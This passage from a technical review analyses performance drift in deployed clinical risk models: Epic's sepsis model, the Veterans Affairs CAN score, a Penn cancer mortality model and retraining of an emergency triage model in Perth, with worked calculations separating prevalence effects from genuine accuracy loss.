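The training data were three to six years old by the time of the Michigan test, but the test also used a different hospital and a different definition of sepsis, so it cannot show how much the model had aged. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher objects that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. If those codes were as incomplete as the ones Rhee and colleagues checked, about two thirds of the true cases in the training data were labelled as not having sepsis. To measure ageing, the researchers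 would have needed Michigan records from 2013 to 2015, graded by the same definition, or a newly trained model of the same kind for comparison.

Later evidence points mainly to faults the model had from the start. For example, it used antibiotic orders as an input, so its alerts could simply reflect what doctors already suspected, as with allopurinol in the Stanford model. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before any treatment or medical test. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC in that study fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment.

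The definition of sepsis also mattered. Other teams had found an AUROC of 0.83 for the same model with a definition based on ICD-10 codes and 0.77 with Sepsis-3, but they tested it in different hospitals, so the definition may explain only part of the difference.

The strongest argument against ageing as the main cause is a much later test of the same model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025, about ten years after Epic had collected the training data. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 at one site to 0.84 at another. If ageing were the main cause, the model should have done badly at every site by then, so the hospital seems to have mattered more than the year.

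Sepsis models can still lose accuracy over time. In intensive care data, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* found that a model trained on data from 2008–2010 made about one more missed diagnosis and seven more false alarms per 100 patients in 2017–2019. The Epic model may have similarly lost some accuracy, but the Michigan test could not show how much.

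### Why alerts increased in the spring of 2020

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported too many alerts. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* gives the usual explanation, that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, a hospital patient with a high fever and fast breathing had a fair chance of having a bacterial infection. During the first wave, the same signs often meant COVID-19. This change would be concept shift and would make many alerts false.

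In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured how far the alerts had risen in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a cut-off of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table shows daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined, with weeks counted from each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

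| Time from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. Part of that increase came from a 35% fall in the number of patients, as hospitals had cancelled planned operations. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%. Fewer admissions can therefore explain at most five of the eleven percentage points by which the share rose.

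They cannot explain why alerts increased by 43%, or 410 a day. The excess was at least that large. If the missing patients had set off alerts at the average rate, the remaining patients would have produced only about 620 a day, and the excess would be about 740.

The weekly figures help to separate the two causes. From one week before the first case to one week after it, the number of patients fell by 16% while the number of alerts hardly changed, as expected if low-risk patients were staying away. From the second week to the fifth, the number of patients fell by only 5%, but alerts rose by 44%. Patients must have been setting off alerts much more often by then, probably because of COVID-19.

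Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy in the 24 hospitals, so we don't know whether those alerts were wrong. Many of the patients were seriously ill, and more than a quarter of those hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care. The virus can also cause sepsis itself. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of patients who tested positive at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. In the first months, a third of the patients with this kind of sepsis died.

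A sepsis alert for a patient with organ failure from COVID-19 is correct if sepsis is defined as organ failure from any infection, but false if it is defined as a bacterial infection that needs antibiotics. Because most hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment. A correct alert could also give a nurse on a COVID-19 ward no new information.

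Most of the model's alerts at Michigan had also been false before the pandemic. If its PPV had stayed at 12%, most of the additional alerts in 2020 would have been false even though the model had become no less accurate. Finding out whether PPV fell would require reviewing the charts of patients flagged before and during the first wave, with the same definition of sepsis for both periods. Michigan still had good reason to pause the alerts, since Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that nurses found the number of alerts untenable. But the pause is stronger evidence that the workload had become too high than that the model's predictions had become worse.

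### Version 2 and the hospitals that kept version 1

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of a logistic regression, is trained on cases identified by the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and lets each hospital fit the model to its own past patients. Hospitals have been slow to switch. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 healthcare organisations were using version 1 in May 2025 and 78 were using version 2. By August, version 2 was running at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

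Michigan had resumed its alerts by the time it moved to version 2 in November 2024. The 2026 test by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The table shows the results for version 2, with each site's cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
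| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, and version 1's PPV at the same sensitivity was only 7% to 14%. The comparison does not show how much version 1's performance had declined over time, because Epic changed the algorithm, the inputs, the definition of sepsis and the training data all at once. The results also show that a hospital cannot rely on another hospital's cut-off, since Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's cut-off of 37.

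The predictions now depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order, so later predictions may still benefit from doctors' decisions about whom to test.

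False alarms remain common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 study of 31,951 hospital stays, found a PPV of 14.5% for an Epic sepsis model, or about six false alerts for every correct one. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the sepsis definition within the first hour and before they had a blood count, when Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores.

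### Three conditions at two German hospitals

The Epic studies tested one model in separate periods. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) followed fixed models from year to year in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. The team, which included staff of the software company Dedalus HealthCare, trained neural networks to identify acute kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at a community hospital, where the training data ended in 2017, and a specialist heart and diabetes centre, where they ended in 2018.

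Although these were risk prediction models, the test resembled phenotype classification because the team scored each patient at the end of the stay, using all the available data, and compared the result with the final diagnosis. Discharge codes do not record when a condition began, so the team could not determine whether an alert would have come in time. The table compares the first and last test years.

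| Hospital and condition | Patients with the condition | Patients flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community, 2018 and 2021: kidney injury | 14.6% → 17.6% | 22.4% → 26.6% | 0.905 → 0.907 |
| Community: delirium | 2.2% → 2.6% | 10.8% → 15.4% | 0.976 → 0.962 |
| Community: sepsis | 1.7% → 1.7% | 11.9% → 17.2% | 0.963 → 0.956 |
| Heart centre, 2019 and 2021: kidney injury | 25.2% → 25.6% | 32.7% → 32.8% | 0.908 → 0.914 |
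| Heart centre: delirium | 3.3% → 2.9% | 20.6% → 20.5% | 0.947 → 0.936 |
| Heart centre: sepsis | 3.7% → 3.9% | 12.8% → 12.8% | 0.974 → 0.984 |

None of the changes in AUROC was statistically significant. But at the community hospital, the sepsis model flagged 45% more patients in 2021 than in 2018, although sepsis was no more common. Even if the model had caught every case, its PPV would have been at most 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link the increase in alerts to longer records, since patients stayed longer and had more observations. Longer records probably also weakened the rule that counted rheumatoid arthritis codes. But they cannot fully explain the increase in sepsis alerts, because records also grew at the heart centre, where alert rates stayed level.

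Calibration got worse for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre, but not for kidney injury at either. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues had labelled sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, and kidney injury from clinical criteria based on laboratory values. They suspect that changes in coding explain the difference. They tested two other explanations, sample size and prevalence, by using less kidney injury data and by making the condition rarer. Calibration stayed stable both times. A direct test would be to label the same patients for sepsis by codes and by a clinical rule, and see whether calibration changes only with the code-based labels.

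The study concludes that the models remained as useful as before, on the basis of decision curve analysis. This method subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the share of patients correctly flagged:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p),

where N is the number of patients and p is the probability at which the model raises an alert. For sepsis at the community hospital, p was 2.67%, so one false alarm cost only 0.027 of a correctly flagged case. The extra 53 false alarms per 1,000 patients therefore counted for about as much as missing 1.5 cases. Nurses who have to respond to each alert might weigh them differently.

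The study reported no surge of alerts at either hospital in 2020, but it gave only yearly averages, which could hide a short surge like the one in the United States. If the share of patients flagged had doubled for six weeks, the average for the year would have risen by about 12%. The community hospital's sepsis alerts rose by 12% in 2020, after an 11% rise the year before.

### How an alert changes its own data

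The German models ran on old records, so they could not affect anyone's treatment. A model used in patient care can affect treatment, and those effects then become part of its next set of training data.

Suppose that 1,000 patients have similar records and that 300 of them would develop sepsis under usual care. The model correctly gives each a risk of 30%, and the hospital raises an alert at 20%. Doctors treat all of them early and prevent half of the cases. The records now show 150 cases of sepsis, and the measured PPV has dropped from 30% to 15%, although every prediction was right when the model made it. In general,

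recorded risk = risk under usual care × (1 − share treated early × share of treated cases prevented).

If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will estimate such patients' risk of sepsis at 15% and stop raising alerts for them. They then lose the early treatment, and the sepsis rate returns to 300 in every 1,000. The next retraining brings the alerts back. Alerts distort the data more when they prevent more cases, so alerts that everyone ignores cause no distortion.

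Definitions of sepsis based on treatment can push the results the other way. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 flagged patients have organ failure not caused by infection. Without an alert, doctors order cultures and antibiotics for 20% of them as a precaution, and these 40 patients meet the definition of sepsis. If the alert persuades doctors to do this for 50%, the number rises to 100. The model's PPV goes up by six percentage points even though no more patients have sepsis.

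Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the accuracy of version 2 in this way. They give two reasons to think the effect was small. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from version 1. Neither reason is conclusive, because prevented cases and extra labels could have cancelled each other out, leaving the rate steady. Alerts from version 1 could also have influenced the older records the hospitals used to tune version 2.

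The Massachusetts test by Dutta and colleagues gives better evidence, because the hospitals stored version 2's scores without showing them to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.89, within the range at the four health systems where alerts were live, so alerts probably did not create most of the model's apparent accuracy. Hospitals can run a model silently before launch, but once staff rely on the alerts, a hospital may be unwilling to turn them off to collect data unaffected by them. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently for this reason.

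When a hospital shows a phenotype classifier's results to doctors, those results can change the records the classifier later uses. For example, the hospital might suggest that doctors add a missing diabetes code. Each accepted suggestion adds a code to the record, and a classifier that counts codes would later count it as further evidence of diabetes, even if the suggestion was wrong. A classifier that researchers run on old records does not have this problem.

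## The Veterans Affairs risk score from 2016 to 2021

The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score estimates how likely a patient is to be hospitalized or die in the near future. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) calculates it every week for more than five million veterans in primary care. The oncologist Ravi Parikh explains in an interview, *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* (HMP Global Learning Network), that clinicians use the score to plan individual patients' care and managers use it to decide where to put services. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), which Parikh worked on, is the main test of how the score's performance has changed over time. It applied one fixed version of the model to five years of records.

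### From probabilities to ranks

*Predicting risk of hospitalization or death among patients receiving primary care* (2013) introduced the original model. Its inputs were demographics, diagnoses, vital signs, drugs, laboratory tests and the previous year's use of care. Of the 4.6 million patients in that study, 2.7% were hospitalized within 90 days and 0.7% died. Hospitalizations therefore made up about four fifths of the events the combined score predicts.

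Kolla and colleagues studied version 2.5, a logistic regression that the VA trained on records from 2016 and introduced in January 2019. *Frailty Trends in an Older Veteran Subpopulation* (Bhalla and Fawcett, 2023) reports that this version produces six scores, one for each combination of outcome (hospitalisation, death or either one) and period (90 days or a year). The VA converts each predicted probability into a percentile rank from 0 to 99. Several VA offices treat veterans who score 90 or more, the top tenth, as high-risk.

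Equal steps in rank can mean very different increases in risk. A score of 50 corresponds to about a 5% probability of hospitalisation within a year, a score of 95 to about 34%, and the highest scores to as much as 93%. Ranks also don't measure the overall level of risk, so if every veteran's risk doubled, all the scores would stay the same.

This matters when researchers use the score as a phenotype classifier, as Bhalla and Fawcett did for frailty. They counted veterans with a one-year score of 75 or more as frail or close to it. This cut-off labels about a quarter of scored veterans every year, however healthy or ill veterans are as a group. In Phoenix, 3,532 veterans in their early seventies who met it in February 2019 had a mean mortality score of 81.5 that month, 76.5 a year later and 76.7 in February 2021. Bhalla and Fawcett conclude that frailty increased in the first year of the pandemic,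 because the mean had stopped falling. But a group chosen for high scores on one date will usually have a lower mean the next time, even if nobody's health changes. That would produce a drop in the first year and little change in the second.

### Five years with the same coefficients

Kolla and colleagues took one score per veteran each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked whether the veteran was hospitalized or died within 90 days. This gave 27,787,152 observations of 7,215,711 people. They recalculated every score with the original coefficients and flagged the highest 10% each year. The first year's results come from the model's training data, but a logistic regression trained on five million patients is unlikely to overfit much.

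No measure changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Over the whole period, PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3% and the false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the higher rate produced 18,288 additional false positives in the final year. Sensitivity barely changed, and AUROC stayed stable.

Calibration got worse, especially in the groups with the highest predicted risk. The average predicted probability was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, while the share of veterans who had an event fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. By 2020, the model was predicting about a quarter more events than occurred. Recalibration would correct the probabilities but leave the veterans ranked in the same order, so the VA would still flag the same people.

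### How much of the fall comes from prevalence

When a model always flags the same share of patients, its PPV depends on the prevalence of the outcome in a simple way:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / share flagged

false positive rate = (share flagged − sensitivity × prevalence) / (1 − prevalence)

The following calculation uses figures published by Kolla and colleagues, who did not do it themselves. The score flagged 9.99% of veterans, and its sensitivity in the first year was 48.4%. If sensitivity had stayed at that level while prevalence fell to 2.97%, PPV would have been 0.484 × 0.0297 / 0.0999, or 14.4%, and the false positive rate would have been 8.8%. The observed values were 14.3% and 8.8%.

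The table repeats the calculation for each year. The sensitivities for the first three years also come from the published counts.

| Scores from December | Had an event within 90 days | Sensitivity | PPV | PPV expected from prevalence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 48.4% | 18.3% | – |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 48.2% | 18.7% | 18.8% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 47.3% | 18.4% | 18.8% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 50.2% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
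| 2020 | 2.97% | 48.0% | 14.3% | 14.4% |

Even a perfect model's PPV would have dropped as prevalence fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. If 9.99% of veterans are flagged and 3.76% have an event, PPV cannot exceed 37.6%. At a prevalence of 2.97%, the maximum is 29.7%. The CAN score's PPV was about 48% of the maximum in both years.

Constant sensitivity is a slight simplification. Under pure prior shift, the 2016 probability cut-off would have flagged only 9.7% of veterans in 2020, because there were fewer cases to flag. To flag a tenth of veterans, the VA would have had to lower the cut-off a little, which would have caught a few more cases. The additional veterans would have been at lower risk than those already flagged, so PPV would have been between 14.4% and 14.9%. The fall in prevalence therefore accounts for roughly 84% to 95% of the fall in PPV.

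Between the 2019 and 2020 scores, PPV fell by 1.4 percentage points, and the change in prevalence explains only about 0.8 points of that fall. The rest came from a drop in sensitivity from 50.2% to 48.0%. Kolla and colleagues did not find this drop significant, but to save computing time they calculated confidence intervals from samples of a million people, which they note made the intervals too wide. With more than 160,000 events in each year, chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The model ranked veterans slightly less accurately in the first pandemic winter than in the winter before, but no less accurately than in 2018.

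### The nineteen inputs that shifted

Kolla and colleagues attribute the drift to both changes in the inputs and the fall in prevalence. They measured each input's change by the standardised mean difference (the difference between two years' averages divided by the standard deviation) and counted 0.1 or more as a shift. Nineteen inputs shifted between 2016 and 2020, nearly all because of changes in the final year. These included office visits, telephone consultations, hospital admissions, days in a hospital bed, blood tests, vital signs and the priority group the VA assigns each veteran.

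Several of these inputs partly measure whether anyone examined the patient. The model compares a normal level of albumin, a blood protein, with having no result. For blood pressure, pulse and breathing rate, it groups missing values with normal ones. A veteran who spoke to a doctor by telephone and had no blood pressure reading would therefore be scored as if the reading had been normal.

Kolla and colleagues tested whether the shifted inputs had caused the drift by retraining the model on 2016 data, first without any of those inputs and then without one category of them at a time. The drift did not shrink on any measure, which is evidence against the inputs as the main cause. The prevalence calculation predicts this result, since events fell by the same amount whichever inputs the model used. The result does not completely rule out the shifted inputs, because the remaining inputs could carry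 some of the same information. The study also did not measure concept shift, so it cannot show whether the risk for patients with a given record had changed.

Using ranks probably protected the score from some of the input changes. If telemedicine lowers nearly everyone's predicted risk by a similar proportion, the order of patients stays about the same. Only changes that affect some veterans more than others can alter who is in the top tenth.

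Diagnoses and drugs stayed close to their 2016 levels, which is encouraging for phenotype classifiers because they rely heavily on both. But the standardised difference is insensitive to changes in uncommon diagnoses. The share of veterans with recorded dementia fell by about a ninth, from 4.4% in 2019 to 3.9% in 2020, which gives a standardised difference of only about 0.025. The share would have had to fall to about 2.6% to count as a shift. Some of the missing patients may have died, and others may have missed the visits at which doctors would have entered the code. Only the second group would be false negatives for a classifier based on dementia codes.

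### Fewer hospital stays or less illness?

Because most of the events are hospital stays, a fall in prevalence can mean that veterans were healthier or that they used hospitals less. Lower hospital use is a much better explanation for the first wave of COVID-19. *Admissions to VA hospitals for emergency conditions down during COVID-19 pandemic* (Mathias, 2020) reports that admissions fell from 77,624 in the six weeks before 11 March 2020 to 45,155 in the following six. Admissions for stroke fell from 1,375 to 661, and those for appendicitis from 236 to 134. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers behind these figures doubted that disease had become less common and thought many patients were staying away for fear of infection.

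Deaths also rose between April and December 2020, when veterans who used VA care died at a rate 18% above what earlier years would have predicted, according to *Excess Mortality Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs Health System* (Weinberger, Rose and colleagues, 2023). Those months fall between the last two periods in which Kolla and colleagues counted events, each of which ran from December to March. If deaths were still 18% above normal in the final period, and had originally made up the same share of events as in the 2013 study, hospital stays would have had to fall by about 31% to bring the total down to 2.97%.

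The model's additional errors could be errors in the labels if the need for hospital care had not fallen at all. In that extreme case, 3.76% of veterans would still have been ill enough for a hospital stay or death in the final period, but about 43,000 of them would have had no recorded event. At its usual sensitivity, the model would have flagged about 21,000 of these veterans, which is more than the entire estimated increase in false positives.

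The pandemic cannot explain most of the fall, however. PPV dropped most between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, from 18.4% to 15.7%. The 90-day period after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so at most about 20 of those days came after 11 March. A 42% fall in events on each of those 20 days would have lowered the 90-day total by 9%, but prevalence fell by 20%. Kolla and colleagues compared 2016 with 2018 for the period before the pandemic, and 2019 with 2020 for the pandemic period. Neither comparison covers the drop from 2018 to 2019, which appears only in the results for all five years.

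One possible cause is the MISSION Act, a law that from June 2019 let more veterans use community hospitals at the VA's expense. Kolla and colleagues do not specify whether stays in those hospitals count as events. If such stays don't count, every stay that moved from a VA hospital to a community hospital would be missing from the recorded events. *Health Care Access Expansions and Use of Veterans Affairs and Other Hospitals* found that earlier expansions of access had moved stays out of VA hospitals, with no change in mortality.

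The move was probably too slow to explain a 20% fall within a year. Hahn, Naiditch and colleagues (2025), in *Intensive Care Unit Admissions Purchased or Delivered by Veterans*, found that intensive care admissions to VA hospitals fell by 21% between 2019 and 2023, while VA-paid admissions elsewhere rose by 47%. Among veterans who also had Medicare, *Cost Shifting for Emergency Care of Veterans With Medicare* found that VA hospitals handled about 26% of emergency visits in both 2016 and 2021. The VA paid for many more community visits in 2021, but Medicare paid for fewer, so part of the change was a shift in payment from Medicare to the VA.

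Another possibility is that the score, after its launch in January 2019, led to extra care that prevented some hospital stays, as a sepsis alert can prevent sepsis. Events should then have become rarer mainly in the top tenth, and sensitivity should have fallen, but it rose to its highest level of the five years. The cause of the drop before the pandemic therefore remains unclear. Monthly counts that separated deaths, stays in VA hospitals and stays elsewhere would narrow the possible causes.

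### A quality measure that depends on the score

Several VA offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. Kolla and colleagues calculated an adapted version of this measure for veterans with a CAN score of 90 or more. The share of these veterans who had no event within 90 days (100% minus PPV) rose from 81.6% for the 2018 scores to 85.7% for the 2020 scores, and from 61.2% to 69.1% among those who had received palliative care.

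In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, Parikh warns that the measure can look stable while the underlying group changes. The published percentages make it possible to separate changes in the measure from changes in the group. The last two columns of the table, calculated from these percentages, show how often veterans with and without an event received palliative care.

| Year of score | Quality measure | High-risk veterans with no event | Received palliative care, event | Received palliative care, no event |
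|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.89% | 81.6% | 6.1% | 2.2% |
| 2019 | 2.61% | 84.3% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 2020 | 2.76% | 85.7% | 6.0% | 2.2% |

The measure was slightly lower in 2020 than in 2018, although veterans in each group were about as likely to receive palliative care in both years. Applying the 2018 rates to the 2020 mix of patients gives 2.73%, close to the actual 2020 figure of 2.76%. An official could have read the fall as a small decline in care. The 2019 dip was different because palliative care became less common in both groups that year.

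The change in the mix therefore distorted the measure by only about 0.15 percentage points, but that is more than the whole fall between 2018 and 2020. A measure that counts only veterans who died or were hospitalized would avoid the problem, but the VA could calculate it only afterwards, when it is too late to offer some of them care.

Palliative care can help people who are not about to die, as Parikh points out, so the rise from 61.2% to 69.1% also does not mean that more of it was wasted. A veteran with advanced cancer who stays out of hospital for 90 days counts as a false positive for the CAN score but may still be suitable for palliative care. HMP Global Learning Network's summary nevertheless describes the rise as a sign of misallocated resources.

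### A cancer model with a fixed probability threshold

Parikh also led a study of a model that flags patients by probability instead of rank. Cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania had used the model since January 2019 to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk was at least 10%, the system prompted the doctor to consider discussing the patient's wishes for care. The study, *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), examined 237,336 visits to 18 clinics in 2019 and 2020.

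| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged as high-risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Sensitivity | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Visits with no laboratory test in the previous six months | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Telemedicine visits | 0.01% | 26.4% |

Death rates were similar in the two periods, as were patients' ages, recorded illnesses and laboratory values, but the model had become less likely to flag patients who would die. Parikh and colleagues calculated sensitivity from each patient's first visit in a period. When they chose a random visit instead, sensitivity was higher in both periods but still fell, from 71.5% to 59.8%.

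The researchers suspect that missing laboratory tests and telemedicine contributed to the fall in predicted risk. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for visits without a recent test and 14.0% for visits with one. If the share of visits without a recent test had stayed at 17.7%, with the same two averages, the overall average would have been about 11.8% instead of 11.0%. Missing tests would then explain about 0.8 of the 2.2 points by which predicted risk fell. The average risk for telemedicine visits was only 0.9 points lower than for visits in person, so telemedicine could explain at most another 0.2 points. More than half of the fall has some other cause, such as an unrecorded change in how ill the patients were.

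The published version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that overall discrimination and calibration did not markedly decline. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, but fewer of them had a predicted risk of at least 10%. The calibration finding is harder to reconcile with the preprint, in which predictions fell by a sixth while death rates stayed similar.

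Models that predict death after surgery showed a similar split. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* found that AUROC hardly changed for one type of model, while the trade-off between PPV and sensitivity became much worse. The study covered a single hospital and included few patients from the first wave.

The lost flags could affect care. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports a randomised trial of prompts based on predicted mortality. Doctors held serious illness conversations at 13.5% of high-risk visits with the prompts and 3.4% without them. With the prompts, the share of patients who received cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. If a prompt has the same effect on each dying patient, the drop in sensitivity at the Pennsylvania clinics would mean about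 17 fewer conversations for every 1,000 patients who die within 180 days.

If the clinics had flagged a fixed share of visits, such as the top 35%, as the VA does with its top tenth, they would probably have kept most of the sensitivity they lost, because the model still ranked patients well. However, flagging a fixed share sends the same number of patients to doctors even when fewer are at risk. It also doesn't suit a phenotype classifier that measures how common a disease is, because the classifier would find the same prevalence every year. Such a classifier needs a fixed cut-off, but it can then miss patients when doctors order fewer tests, as the cancer model did.

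## Tests of retraining, pretraining and drift detection

The Veterans Affairs score and the Pennsylvania cancer model still ranked patients well when their probabilities or cut-offs were no longer accurate. A hospital can fix this by correcting the output without changing the rest of the model. If the ranking gets worse, the hospital has to refit the model, unless the developers trained it in a way that makes its performance decline more slowly. Researchers have tested all of these remedies on records from later years, but nearly always with prediction models. For a phenotype classifier, most of these fixes would require new chart reviews.

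### Recalibrating the output

Recalibration replaces each prediction with

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds,

where an analyst estimates a and b from recent patients with known outcomes. Changing only a, with b fixed at 1, raises or lowers everyone's risk, just like the correction for prior shift. Changing b also makes the predictions more or less extreme. Neither affects AUROC as long as b is positive. With only two numbers to estimate, a few hundred labelled patients may be enough.

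Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) ran an early long-term study of when models need this, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They built seven models of hospital-acquired kidney injury from 2003 admissions to Veterans Affairs hospitals, each with a different statistical or machine learning method, and tested them on the next nine years of admissions. AUROC remained stable for all seven, at roughly 0.75 according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, but every model came to overpredict risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If that fall were a pure prior shift, the right correction would be a = −0.23, which turns a predicted risk of 20% into 16.5%.

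Overprediction kept growing in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and neural network. Davis and colleagues link the overprediction mainly to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between methods to changes in how the inputs related to kidney injury. Adjusting a model's intercept cannot correct a changed relationship between one input and the outcome.

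A single recalibration may also become outdated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes EuroSCORE, a model of death in hospital after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% as patients' recorded risk factors worsened, but the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Dividing every prediction by 1.4 would have corrected the model at the start of the period, but by the end the corrected model would have predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred.

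*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* advises that recalibration is often enough when the old and new data differ little, and that larger differences may call for new weights on some or all inputs. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* used a statistical test to choose the smallest change that fit recent patients about as well as a complete refit. In 24 quarterly checks, the test left the model unchanged 12 times, recalibrated it 7 times and refitted it 5 times. In six yearly checks, it left the model unchanged only twice. A longer interval gives changes more time to build up and gives the test more patients with which to detect them.

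That second effect matters for phenotype classifiers. A test based on 50 newly reviewed charts would nearly always result in keeping the classifier, because so few charts can reveal only very large errors.

### Six years of emergency triage in Perth

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, measured how much regular retraining helps. Their model used what a triage nurse records when a patient arrives at an emergency department in Perth, Western Australia, to predict whether the hospital would admit the patient. They trained the model, which combines many small decision trees, on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

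The table compares a fixed model with models retrained every three or six months. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Measure | Original model, 2016–2017 | Never updated, 2018–2023 | Retrained half-yearly | Retrained quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Sensitivity | 57.2% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
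| Specificity | 92.9% | 90.8% | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Daily bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |

The fixed model's AUROC was higher in 2018–2023 than in 2016–2017, but the retrained models did better still on the same patients. The gain in AUROC was only 0.018, but half-yearly retraining also halved the false positive rate, from 9.2% to 4.6%, at nearly the same sensitivity. At the 30% admission rate of these years, PPV would rise from about 75% to 86%.

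The model forecasts how many beds the hospital needs by adding up all the patients' admission probabilities. The bed error is the gap between this sum and the actual number of admissions. Chance alone would make even a perfectly calibrated model miss by about four beds on a typical day, so the value of 0.04 for 2016–2017 implies that overestimates on some days cancelled underestimates on others. The measure therefore reflects lasting bias. The hospital admitted about 62 patients a day, so the fixed model's bias was about 12% of admissions and the half-yearly model's was about 6%.

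Bed error also rose over the six years in the retrained models, even as their AUROC improved. Part of the reason may be changes in the admission rate, which rose from 28.1% in 2022 to 32.5% in 2023. If a model's average prediction had matched the 2016–2022 rate of 29.9%, its forecast for 2023 would have been five to six beds a day too low. A health agency that estimates disease prevalence by averaging a phenotype classifier's probabilities makes the same kind of calculation, so its estimate can be wrong in the same way even when AUROC is excellent.

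The two retraining schedules did not differ significantly, so this hospital would gain little from retraining every three months. Williams and colleagues did not test recalibration alone, which might have removed much of the bed error with less effort.

### All past data or a recent window

Each retraining in Perth used all the earlier data, which came to about 436,000 visits by the end of 2021. Performance dropped most in the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave, but that quarter's visits made up only about 4% of the data for the next retraining. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest testing shorter training windows.

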